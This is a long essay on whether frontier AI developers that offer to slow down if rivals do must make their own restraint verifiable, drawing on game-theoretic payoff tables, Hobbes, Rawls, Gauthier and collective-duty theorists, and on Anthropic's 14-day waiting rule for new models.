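# The duty of AI developers to make their own safety restraint verifiable to competitors

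## What it means to restrain oneself and to prove it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models. They compete hard, and a lead of a few months is worth a great deal to them. A developer restrains itself when, for the sake of safety, it gives up something it could do and would gain from, such as a training run, a release or a faster pace of research. Some developers say they would restrain themselves if their rivals did. Whether a developer that says this must also let others check its conduct is a moral question, but the answer depends partly on what outsiders can check and on how rivals come to trust one another.

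The question became practical in 2026. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself* described how much of Anthropic's programming its Claude models now did. It also said that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed with which developers could verify each other's conduct, and if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,200 employees of several AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not want any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published two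 essays. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slower progress and proposed three steps towards it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation and listed what Anthropic was doing voluntarily in the meantime.

Outsiders had reasons to doubt this. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the June offer was a genuine call to slow down. And in February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, as Nolan (2026) recalled in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said at the time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. A sceptic will see that as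 an excuse, but refusing to stop alone is also roughly what game theory predicts an honest company would do.

### The assurance game

In an assurance game, each party prefers to restrain itself if the other does, and prefers not to otherwise. Suppose that two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves, and that each scores every outcome by how good it considers that outcome, counting safety as well as profit. The scores below are invented, and each cell lists the developer's own score first.

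| | Rival restrains itself | Rival presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains itself** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Developer presses ahead** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both developers hold back, each gets 9, the best score. If only one holds back, the other gets 8, because it wins the market but faces the extra danger. The one that held back gets 0, because it loses its position and gains hardly any safety. If both press ahead, each gets 7. So neither wants to press ahead if its rival is really holding back, since it would get 8 instead of 9. But a developer that holds back because it wrongly believes its rival is doing the same gets 0, when it could have had 7 by pressing ahead.

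Let *p* be the probability the developer assigns to its rival restraining itself. Restraint then has an expected score of 9*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 9*p*, and pressing ahead has an expected score of 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 9*p* ≥ 7 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 7/8. A developer that is 80 per cent sure its rival will restrain itself should therefore press ahead, for an expected score of 7.8 rather than 7.2, even though it sincerely wants both of them to hold back.

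The threshold is high because the developer gains only 1 point by correctly trusting a restrained rival (9 instead of 8) but loses 7 by wrongly trusting one that presses ahead (0 instead of 7). It therefore needs odds of seven to one that the rival is restrained. If holding back alone scored 6 instead of 0, as it might where the sacrifice is small and brief, even odds would be enough.

Assurance, in this sense, is enough justified confidence that others will restrain themselves to make one's own restraint reasonable. A developer that opens its own conduct to inspection raises its rival's confidence, though it learns nothing about the rival by doing so. The rival is making the same calculation, so once its confidence passes 7/8 it has reason to hold back, which gives the first developer grounds for confidence in turn. Promises provide little assurance because even a developer that plans to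 press ahead gains if its rival holds back (a payoff of 8 instead of 7). It therefore has a motive to promise restraint whatever its plans, and such a promise is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check.

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) places the developers in a different and harder game. Raising the 8 in the table to 10 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. Pressing ahead is then better whatever the rival does, scoring 10 rather than 9 if the rival holds back and 7 rather than 0 if it does not. Certainty that the rival has stopped no longer helps, because a developer still gains by pressing ahead. Restraint therefore needs a response to breaches as well as a way of detecting them. If a breach is detected with probability *q* and the offender then loses *f* points, keeping the agreement is better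 only when *q* times *f* is more than 1, the point that the breach would have gained.

The rival may respond only by returning to the race, which leaves the offender with a payoff of 7 instead of 9. With payoffs counted monthly, it takes three months of renewed racing to cancel out the offender's gain from a breach that stays hidden for six months. But if the offender gained a lasting lead in those six months, the response comes too late to matter.

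The facts that Axios cited do not show which game developers are in, because in both games AI may be safer if everyone slows down, and whoever slows down alone risks defeat. The games differ over whether a developer would still press ahead if it knew that its rivals had stopped, and Anthropic's June text contains evidence for both answers. An offer to slow down if others verifiably do so fits the assurance game. But Favaro and Clark also described an "enormous" temptation to cheat in secret, since a developer that kept going during a pause might come out ahead, which corresponds to the score of 10 in the prisoner's dilemma. The two passages are consistent if Anthropic believes that its rivals' scores differ from its own, and any developer could believe the same about its rivals.

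A company that says "we would if they would" is claiming to prefer mutual restraint to winning. Outsiders cannot observe that preference. If the claim is true, the main thing keeping the company from restraining itself is a lack of assurance that its rivals would too. Its rivals, if they are also sincere, lack the same assurance about it.

### Three duties that people run together

A developer might have a duty to restrain itself, a duty to let others check its restraint, and a duty to help build the means of checking. Arguments made in 2026 often conflate these duties, but a company can fulfil any one of them and neglect the others.

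OpenAI's pause is an example of restraint without verification. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, disclosed that the company had paused training of its most capable models in September. If its account is true, OpenAI did hold back, but a pause can't reassure rivals while it lasts if they learn about it only afterwards. Anthropic committed to outside scrutiny before it announced its restraint. In September it agreed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. More than two months later, it announced the waiting period that such evaluators might check.

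The July letter concerns only the duty to build the tools for restraint. Its signatories held that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and wanted someone to develop them. Dean Ball of OpenAI said in a statement that he did not know whether it would ever be necessary to slow AI down, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the statement on thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

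These duties have different grounds, and the 7/8 threshold affects them differently. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, treats the duty of restraint as unconditional. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying that outcome, whatever its competitors do. If he is right, no developer may wait for assurance before it holds back, and the threshold shows when a developer would be tempted to wait but doesn't justify waiting. Anthropic replies in its June text that a unilateral pause is possible immediately but "accomplishes much less", since it changes who is in front without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The disagreement is about whether a lone pause deserves the 0 it gets in the table. If it only hands the lead to someone less careful, 0 is about right. If it delays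 the danger for everybody, or shames others into following, the score should be higher and the case for waiting is weaker.

A developer's duty to allow checks depends on what it asks of others. A company that restrains itself and asks nothing of anyone has less to prove than one whose stated policy depends on what its rivals do.

Anthropic in particular can hardly escape the duty to help build verification systems, because its June offer takes effect only once they exist. A company that made its restraint conditional on tools nobody has, and then left others to build them, would have offered very little. Anthropic seems to have recognized this. Favaro and Clark said that The Anthropic Institute would do research towards such systems and help build them.

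### Proof to whom, and how good

A claim is verifiable to a particular party if that party can check it without already trusting the developer. The texts of 2026 differ on who should do the checking. In June, the developers themselves were to verify that others around the world had actually stopped or slowed. By September, Amodei was assigning the work to third-party evaluators, whom he called the key step for verifiability. Experts who spoke to Nolan about the July letter said the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could confirm a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

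The audience for the proof matters a good deal. Rivals' next move depends on it, but they are also the last people to whom a developer wants to show its methods. Governments can compel disclosure and punish, so they could supply the response to breaches that a prisoner's dilemma requires. An evaluator can inspect secrets on everyone's behalf, but rivals must then trust the evaluator. The public sees only what somebody publishes, and acts on it slowly, as voters and customers.

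Proof also varies in strength. The weakest form is a plain statement, which the audience can only trust is honest. One example is Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

A published figure is firmer evidence of restraint, because someone may later show that it was false. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits with perplexity as the shared metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a more capable model, at least at prediction. Readers must still trust that the company measured correctly and tested its best model.

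An outside audit shifts trust to the auditor's honesty, competence and access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, and that in November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Technical proof would be stronger than an audit. It would use evidence from the machines themselves, such as a cryptographic record of what a set of chips computed, which a checker could test without relying on anyone's word. That evidence still wouldn't show whether the company had other chips.

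Anthropic sets detectability as a more modest standard than any of these. A breach is detectable if it would probably come to light, even if nobody can confirm good conduct. Favaro and Clark think even detectability is harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and the inputs are general-purpose.

### The 14-day limit

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in mid-November that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. Twelve days later, Amodei announced a numerical rule aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input.

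As Häggström quotes the terms, Anthropic "will adopt, as an experiment" a waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". For the first 14 days after training such a model, the company will not apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". It may use the new model for safety and security work from the start, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The wording also allows Anthropic to keep using older models for capabilities research during the waiting period. Amodei said that the period might grow longer.

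The law he wants would be stricter. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" and impose an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of the 14-day wait if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of AI-driven acceleration. The median estimated delay is about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. With a 60-to-90-day wait, the median delays rise to about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All of these medians come from very wide distributions. Häggström multiplies 14 days by six generations of models, gets 84 days, and finds the offer close to worthless.

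Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the two periods to investor pressure. The table suggests a reason that would apply even to a company under no such pressure. A company that waits briefly loses little if nobody else waits, so it needs little assurance, but a three-month wait could use up its whole lead. Amodei, quoted in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, says US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". This explanation does not answer Häggström's objection, since he denies that a company in this position is entitled to consider what it would lose by falling behind.

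A rival that would match the limit if it believed the limit was real cannot be sure from the public record that the rule has yet applied to anything. Parekh describes the 14-day version as already in use inside Anthropic, but Amodei wrote that the company "will adopt" it. The rule also has no effect until a qualifying model finishes training.

The rival would then need to know when the clock started. Training has several stages, and staff can use a model before the final version exists. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a METR chart that includes internal snapshots of Anthropic's models, dated by when most employees could use them. If staff use a snapshot for research in week one and the company declares training complete in week five, it is unclear whether anyone has broken the rule. Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for internal research.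 That would at least start the clock at a public event, although an outsider would still have to find out what the company did internally.

Anthropic decides for itself which models count as advancing the frontier. If it decides that a model does not, a rival would want to see the test results behind that decision.

How the developer uses the model during the 14 days matters most and is the hardest part to show. The rival would need records of what the new model did on every cluster where it ran, some reason to think the records are complete, and a way to sort the work by purpose. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum, with mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data at one end. Suppose the developer spends the first week using the new model to fix security flaws in the software that also runs training, and training gets faster as a result. The same lines of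 code can be permitted or forbidden work, and only someone who knew why an engineer had asked for them could tell which.

Finally, the rival would have to see all this again for the next model, because Anthropic calls the limit an experiment and can end it at any time.

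## The view that a developer asking for restraint owes rivals proof of its own

A developer that says it would slow down if its rivals did has asked them for something. On the most demanding view of what it owes in return, keeping its word is not enough, and it must also let the rivals see that it is keeping it. Most of the reasons for this view come from philosophers who were not writing about AI. Put in order, they make this argument:

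1. A developer that asks its rivals to restrain themselves has a duty to seek mutual restraint.
2. Whoever has a duty to seek an end must take the steps towards it that are necessary and within its power.
3. Rivals cannot reasonably restrain themselves without assurance that the developer is doing so too.
4. The developer may not plead its rivals' unwillingness as an excuse while it leaves them in doubt about its own.
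5. Rivals can tell whether the developer is restraining itself only if it lets them check.
6. So the developer must let its rivals check.

The first premise needs some defence, because asking for something doesn't usually oblige anyone to pursue it. The duty comes from the danger, since each developer in a race that threatens everyone has reason to look for a way out. A developer that asks the others to hold back has admitted the danger. One that hasn't asked can still dispute it, but its silence doesn't make the race any safer, so it can't escape the duty just by keeping quiet.

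### Seeking peace without assurance

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without a government. Each may do whatever he thinks will keep him alive, so nobody is safe. Hobbes reasoned that everyone should therefore seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, and otherwise fight. From this he derived a second rule, that a person should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up his right to do anything he likes, and should keep only as much liberty as he would allow others. Anthropic's June offer is conditional in the same way.

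The chapter also gives a famous reason not to go first. Whoever performs his side of a bargain first "has no assurance the other will perform after", and if no power can compel the other party, he merely betrays himself to an enemy. Any reasonable suspicion makes such a bargain void. A wary developer might conclude that it has no duty without such assurance.

That reading is hard to reconcile with Chapter 15, where Hobbes distinguishes two ways in which the laws of nature bind. They always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, but they bind *in foro externo*, in outward action, only when following them would not ruin the person who does so. Someone whom others would prey upon is excused from acting on the laws, but he must still want them to take effect, with "an unfeigned and constant endeavour". Someone who breaks the laws despite having sufficient security that others will keep them is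 seeking war.

A developer that sincerely wants mutual restraint, and is waiting for it, must differ somehow from one that only says so. The obvious difference would be that the sincere developer works to fix the lack of assurance that is holding everyone back. Hobbes reasons in much the same way about mediators. He says that a law that commands peace as the end also commands mediation as the means to peace, and safe conduct for mediators as the means to mediation.

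Granting an envoy safe conduct exposes nobody, though, while opening training records to a competitor might expose a good deal, and Hobbes never requires a step that would make a person prey to others. His argument supports a duty to give whatever assurance one can give without ruin. This requires some assurance, but much less than full disclosure.

Another of his laws leads more directly to the conclusion. Under it, nobody making peace may keep a right that he is not content for everyone else to keep. Anthropic's June offer depends on others "verifiably" slowing down. By this rule, a developer that sets such a condition cannot keep the right to refuse verification itself. The rule requires equal terms but doesn't settle who must accept verification first.

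One passage in *Leviathan* counts against this view. Hobbes holds that a promise to accuse oneself, without assurance of pardon, is invalid, and a developer that opens its logs is in effect promising to hand over evidence of its own breaches. His main reason, that nobody can bind himself not to resist punishment by force, applies only weakly to a company that risks a fine or the loss of a lead. His further point, that unwilling testimony is worth little, applies better and suggests that someone other than the developer should collect the evidence. He also says elsewhere that no one is a fit judge in his own cause.

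John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, reaches a similar point without relying on Hobbes's low opinion of people. He is discussing public goods, such as national defence, which everyone receives in the same amount whether or not they have paid. Following the economist A. K. Sen, he separates two problems. In the isolation problem, each person chooses sensibly given what the others do, but the outcome is worse for everyone than another they could have reached. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. The remedy is to find a binding joint undertaking that would be better for all. The assurance problem is to keep such an undertaking going. Each person will contribute only if the others do, so each needs to know that the others are contributing.

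Rawls argues that the assurance problem would remain even if the same sense of justice moved everyone. People with that sense do their share when they believe that enough others will do theirs, but they can't directly check whether others are doing so. A developer that takes a request for proof as an accusation has therefore misunderstood it, because an honest rival would ask the same of an honest company. Declaring good intentions doesn't answer the request either, since the problem arises even when everyone has them.

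Rawls, like Hobbes, turns to enforcement rather than disclosure. His remedy is a binding rule with penalties that the state may never have to use. Someone could therefore accept the argument so far and conclude that developers owe one another only support for a law. But officials can punish only the breaches they discover, so they would need much the same evidence as rivals would. The law that Amodei has proposed also does not yet exist, and no government has authority over both American and Chinese developers.

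Rawls doubts that mutual confidence could replace enforcement in a large community. Frontier developers may have a better chance than taxpayers of relying on mutual confidence, because they are few and each one's conduct makes a noticeable difference. Rawls also says a general belief that the sovereign is effective can be enough to keep people contributing. Among AI developers, such a belief would be dangerous if it were false, because the honest ones would hold back while another raced. Assurance in the third premise must therefore mean assurance based on evidence.

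### When everyone blames everyone else

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, asks in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) whether you must still do your part in a joint venture when others refuse to do theirs. He thinks their refusal can excuse you, but only if you would have done your part had they been willing. He also denies that people who are all unwilling can excuse one another.

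Suppose developers A and B each say they would hold back if the other would. If both are sincere, neither has the excuse of an unwilling partner. If only one is sincere, only that one has the excuse. If neither is sincere, both excuses fail because neither developer was willing to hold back. The two excuses therefore cannot both succeed, even though both companies may go on offering them for years.

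Two sincere developers both have the excuse of ignorance, because neither knows that the other is willing to show restraint. Ignorance is a respectable excuse for someone who has tried to remedy it, but here each developer has the evidence that the other needs. A developer that complains about a rival's lack of restraint while keeping its own willingness obscure is helping to give that rival an excuse.

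Goodin's condition does not fully establish the fourth premise, because it requires only that a party *be* willing, and a developer that kept its willingness completely secret would meet it. Stephanie Collins's *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) helps support the rest of the premise. Collins assumes that only an agent can have a duty to act and that a loose set of people is not an agent. This seems to leave nobody with a duty when only an organized group could do some good thing and no such group exists. Collins therefore gives individuals "collectivisation duties" to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it has the duty to do the thing itself.

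Frontier developers are in roughly this position. None of them can slow the whole industry alone, and they have no common way of deciding to do it. Gendreau (2020), reviewing Collins's later book *Group Duties*, distinguishes organized groups from looser ones by their shared decision-making procedure and shared goals. So the developers may not yet have a joint duty to slow down. If Collins is right, each would still have a duty to help create an arrangement that would let them slow down together.

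Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, argues that individuals have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate, so that together they can do more good than they would separately. Goodin's argument lacked this signaling, without which willingness does nothing to bring a group together.

A developer can signal restraint without proving it, for instance by issuing a press release, which it could do whether or not it was holding back. If the signal is meant to get others to coordinate, they need a reason to believe it. This inference goes beyond what Collins argues, and it turns a duty to speak up into a duty to offer evidence.

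Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, replies to Collins that collective obligations depend first on what people know, and only then on how their group is organized. She describes a trail ride on which her friend Jane fell badly and the two other riders stopped. They needed no procedure for deciding, presumably because each could see both Jane and the other rider. Developers can't observe one another this way. If Schwenkenbecher is right, their joint duty to slow down may not arise until they know more, so a developer could put the duty off indefinitely by staying opaque. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable has a reason to accept a prior duty not to stay opaque.

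It is less clear how much a developer must do before its rivals respond. Elizabeth Kahn, a political theorist at Durham University, applies Collins's idea to structural injustice. She argues that people who are likely to contribute to such injustice in future have precautionary duties now, which require them to "act responsively with a view to forming a collective" that can end it. Acting responsively means adjusting to what others do. Applied to developers, this means that a company that offered its rivals something they could check and got no response would have fulfilled its duty for the moment, and would not have to keep revealing more while they revealed nothing.

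### Why a cooperator needs others to recognize it

So far the argument has assumed that developers care about their duties. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to justify moral constraint without assuming that people care about duty. He contrasted a straightforward maximizer, who always does whatever best serves his own goals, with a constrained maximizer, who keeps fair agreements with people he expects to keep them too, even when cheating would bring him more. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarizes Gauthier's main claim as that it is rational to acquire a moral disposition towards others who share it, because this gives one the highest utility practically attainable in dealing with them.

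That can be true only if people can tell who has the disposition. Gauthier called people "translucent". *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) quotes his explanation that others can discover their disposition "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". In his account, whether cooperation benefits people depends on how translucent they are.

He ranked four outcomes, which in the prisoner's dilemma version of the earlier scores are worth 10 for cheating a cooperator, 9 for cooperating together, 7 when nobody cooperates and 0 for being cheated. Call a developer reliable if it holds back with any rival that it recognizes as reliable, and opportunistic if it always presses ahead. Three quantities then matter:

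- *s* is the share of reliable developers among those it might deal with.
- *m* is the probability that two reliable developers recognize each other and both hold back.
- *e* is the probability that a reliable developer fails to recognize an opportunist which has recognized it, and so holds back alone.

In every other case both developers press ahead and score 7. A reliable developer gains 2 points over that when it finds a partner and loses 7 when an opportunist fools it, so its expected score is 7 + 2*sm* − 7(1 − *s*)*e*. An opportunist gains 3 points whenever it fools a reliable developer, so its expected score is 7 + 3*se*. Reliability therefore pays when

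*m*/*e* > 3/2 + 7(1 − *s*)/(2*s*).

| Share of developers that are reliable | *m*/*e* must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 15.5 |
| 50 per cent | 5 |
| 80 per cent | about 2.4 |

In the middle row, if reliable developers recognize each other 60 per cent of the time and opportunists fool them 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is 6, and reliability scores 7.25 against 7.15 for opportunism. If recognition falls to 30 per cent and nothing else changes, reliability scores 6.95, which is worse than both opportunism and never trusting anyone. Reliability scores lower because the developer is harder to recognize, even though its intentions are the same.

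A developer has far more control than a person over how easily others can read its intentions, since it decides what to publish, what records to keep and whom to let in. Gauthier's reasoning thus gives a sincere developer a selfish motive to make its intentions easy to read, because otherwise sincere rivals can't distinguish it from an insincere developer.

The motive for openness is weaker than it looks if only one side is open. Suppose a developer starts from the bad case, with *m* at 30 per cent and *e* at 10 per cent, and becomes open enough that sincere rivals and opportunists both recognize it twice as often. On Gauthier's definition, both probabilities double, and the developer's score falls slightly, from 6.95 to 6.9. But an opportunist that presses ahead whatever it sees doesn't need to recognize anyone, so openness would double *m* while leaving *e* at 10 per cent, and the score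 would rise to 7.25. The losses in this model come from holding back with the wrong partner, so a developer also needs to tell which rivals are sincere.

Philosophers have found several faults in Gauthier's argument. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but objects that it may work only for a single newcomer to a population that follows rules without calculating. Frontier developers do calculate, so none of them can treat the share of reliable rivals as fixed. This seriously weakens the claim that reason alone would make them reliable. It does less damage to the claim that reliable developers need to recognize each other, because strategic companies would need to do so at least as much.

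*Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's theory, argues that once a constrained maximizer has entered an agreement with another, the same reasoning that led him to agree gives him reason to cheat. Companies are also hard to trust because they change leaders, investors and policies, and Anthropic itself dropped a central pledge in February. Proof of good character at the signing would therefore not be enough, and a rival would need to be able to check conduct for as long as the agreement lasted.

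Later game theory offers a way to avoid the question of character. *Translucent Players* (2016) attributes cooperation in one-off, anonymous experiments to the players' fear of discovery. A player who plans to defect may worry that the other will find out and defect too, or that people will think worse of him. Suppose that a rival will hold back unless it discovers a developer's plan to race, and that it discovers such plans with probability *t*. Racing then brings the developer 10 − 3*t* points, against 9 for holding back, so racing is better only if *t* is below 1/3. If the developer raises *t* above that level, holding back becomes its better option. A rival that knows this need not judge the developer's sincerity, which is why this is probably the best argument for the fifth premise.

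### The first versions of the argument about AI

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They named five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. Four concern gains and losses: a large gain if everyone develops AI responsibly (shared upside), a large loss if nobody does (shared downside), a small loss for a company that cooperates alone (low exposure), and a small gain for one that defects while others cooperate (low advantage). The fifth is confidence that the others will cooperate (high trust).

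Their advice included correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do, and making it common knowledge that everyone understands what they stand to gain or lose together. Both would help if the obstacle were misunderstanding, but they wouldn't reassure a company that understands the stakes and suspects a competitor of cheating. Checks would address that suspicion directly. If they worked quickly, they would also reduce what an honest company could lose and what a cheat could gain, since the cheat would have less time to pull ahead.

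The following year, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage and a large group of co-authors, examined how far developers could make verifiable claims about their systems and how far others could assess them. Under its definitions, a developer earns trust by providing evidence for its claims, and is trustworthy if it routinely provides enough. The burden of proof falls on whoever makes the claim, which suits a company that asks for restraint. A developer that took this standard seriously would try to replace statements of intention, such as "We would slow down if they did," with statements about conduct that others could check, such as "We have not trained a larger model since September."

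The co-authors' report mainly concerns claims that AI systems are safe, secure, fair or protective of privacy, not claims that a company is holding back. It also warns that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development and that laws and their enforcement matter greatly. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post Amodo wrote after the July 2026 letter, traces the whole field of AI verification to that report. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an obvious interest in the subject. The claims it wants to make provable are much closer to restraint, such as that a set of chips is running models and not training them, but it describes its own system as a pilot. For now, then, the words "within its power" in the second premise excuse developers from a good deal of proof.

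### Restraint in secret

One objection to the whole argument is that a developer fulfills a duty of restraint by restraining itself, just as a driver who stays sober owes other motorists no breath test. Häggström's unconditional duty of restraint also suggests that a company that holds back has done what it ought to, with or without a certificate.

This is a correct account of the duty of restraint, even for a secret pause like the one OpenAI reported, but the argument concerns the duty to seek *mutual* restraint. A driver who stays sober removes his own share of the danger because no one else drives drunk as a result. When a developer pauses, however, a rival may do the work it gave up. If the developer paused because of the danger, it has the same reason to care what the rival does.

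The objection helps only a developer that has already restrained itself unconditionally. The companies that most need an objection are those that say they will hold back when others do. They have not yet restrained themselves, so they can't claim to have already done their duty.

Such a company has no restraint to show yet, so the proof it owes at this stage is mostly that it is ready to have a pause verified. It can let others check its statements about what it is doing now, and it can set up records and access in advance so that rivals can check any pause from the first day.

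### A choice of means

The more damaging objection is to the second premise. A duty to seek an agreement doesn't entail a duty to use every means of getting one. A government that ought to seek peace, for example, need not publish its ciphers. The premise covers only necessary steps, and hardly any particular form of proof is necessary. A developer might admit an auditor, support a law with inspectors, or propose a sacrifice so small that its rivals would need little confidence to match it.

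The sixth line of the argument is therefore too strong as it stands, because rivals have no right to inspect a developer by whatever method they prefer. The revised conclusion is that the developer must provide some adequate form of assurance but may choose which. It may not reject each method in turn on the grounds that others are available, since a company that does so has stopped seeking the agreement.

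The lack of a perfect verification method does not release the developer from this duty. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that someone whose promise turns out to be impossible to keep still owes its value or, if that is impossible too, a sincere attempt to do as much as he can. Hobbes was writing about promises already made, but the same standard seems fair for a developer whose offer depends on verification that nobody can yet fully provide.

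A duty with so many conditions can't be absolute. A developer may refuse a particular check that would ruin it or expose dangerous knowledge to theft. If every available check would do one or the other, the duty no longer binds the developer. The more a developer asks its rivals to risk, the better its reasons must be for withholding proof.

### Who could complain

Goodin, in the summary of a talk in Stockholm, gives grounds for doubting that a developer that fails in this duty wrongs its rivals. He holds that we have no general duty to help others do their duty, but arguably do have one to *let* them do it, and that we owe it mainly to the people to whom they owe theirs. Developers owe restraint to the people the race endangers, so if one company's secrecy keeps another from holding back, those people have the main complaint.

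Withholding proof might prevent a rival from doing its duty or merely fail to help it, and the difference matters here. In one sense nobody is preventing the rival, since it can stop training whenever it likes, but it would give up a lot by stopping while the developer appears to be racing. A company that has paused in secret keeps this pressure on its rival after leaving the race itself, and could end it by showing that it has paused. That looks more like preventing the rival from doing its duty than like declining to help, though the line between the two is not sharp.

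Once the companies have made an agreement, the developer owes proof to the rival itself, as part of what they agreed. Hobbes held in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that whoever transfers a right also transfers the means of enjoying it, as far as he can, so the seller of a mill may not divert the stream that drives it. A rival that gives up a training run in exchange for a developer's restraint has bargained for the ability to keep holding back without losing its position, and it can't reasonably do that without knowing whether the developer is holding back too.

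Before any agreement, the proof is meant for rivals to examine, but a developer owes it mainly to everyone else. Only the person owed a duty can waive it, so two developers that agreed to take each other's word and let nobody check would still have that duty to everyone else.

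## The view that proof is owed only if rivals give it too

A developer might accept everything so far and still say that it will open itself to checks only when its rivals do. Such a developer is willing to be checked, but denies that it owes proof to competitors who offer none.

Part of the case for this view is that proving restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. An open developer's engineers spend time answering evaluators' questions, and more people learn its methods. Outsiders also hear about its accidents but not those of a closed rival, so customers may think the open company is more dangerous. IFP, a Washington think tank, holds that policies on automated AI research should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A moral duty that only conscientious companies obeyed would disadvantage them in this way.

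The company may also fear losing ground to the least careful developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to study safety. This argument about pausing applies to disclosure only where disclosure slows a company down or helps others go faster. Publishing a new training method would help competitors, but letting an auditor read a log of how staff used a model probably wouldn't.

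The view can also be defended on grounds of fairness. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argued that when some people neglect their part of a shared moral task, the rest should not have to bear a greater moral burden than they would if everyone complied. This principle limits a closed developer's duty to open up but leaves a substantial part of it in place. If every developer opened up, each would still have to pay for evaluators and answer their questions, so each owes that much whatever the others do. A developer may refuse only the extra loss it would suffer because others stay closed, such as losing customers to a rival whose accidents they never heard about.

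### What Anthropic made conditional

In its documents, Anthropic mostly attaches the condition of reciprocity to restraint rather than to openness. Its scaling policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company commits to following the industry recommendations only where it "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same, but it promises to publish risk reports, with some redactions, whatever anyone else does. The condition in the June offer applied to slowing down, not to helping build the means of verification. In September, Amodei put no condition on embedded evaluators but left limits on pace to coordination among companies and governments. The July letter was addressed to the government and did not ask any employer to open itself to outside scrutiny.

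A company that makes its safety measures depend on its rivals' is also deciding what it will do when it doesn't know what they are doing, which is most of the time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's earlier policy started from strong protections and allowed the company to weaken them if competitors weren't adopting similar ones. Since February the policy has started from a lower level, and Anthropic will add stronger protections only if others do or if it has a clear lead. (It did not lower any protection already in place.) If companies could see each other's conduct perfectly, the two rules would often lead to the same result. When they can't, the strong protections stay in place under the old rule but aren't added under the new one.

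### How two companies can keep their word and race

Suppose developers A and B each promise, "I will slow down if you verifiably slow down." If A can't check whether B has slowed down, A may carry on without breaking its promise, even if B has stopped every training run. The same is true of B if it can't check A.

| Whom the other can check | Outcomes in which both keep their promises |
|---|---|
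| Neither | Any outcome, including both racing |
| Only A | Any outcome except A slowing while B races |
| Both | Both slow down, or both race |

In the first row the promises rule out nothing, so each company can race indefinitely and still describe its offer truthfully whenever anyone asks.

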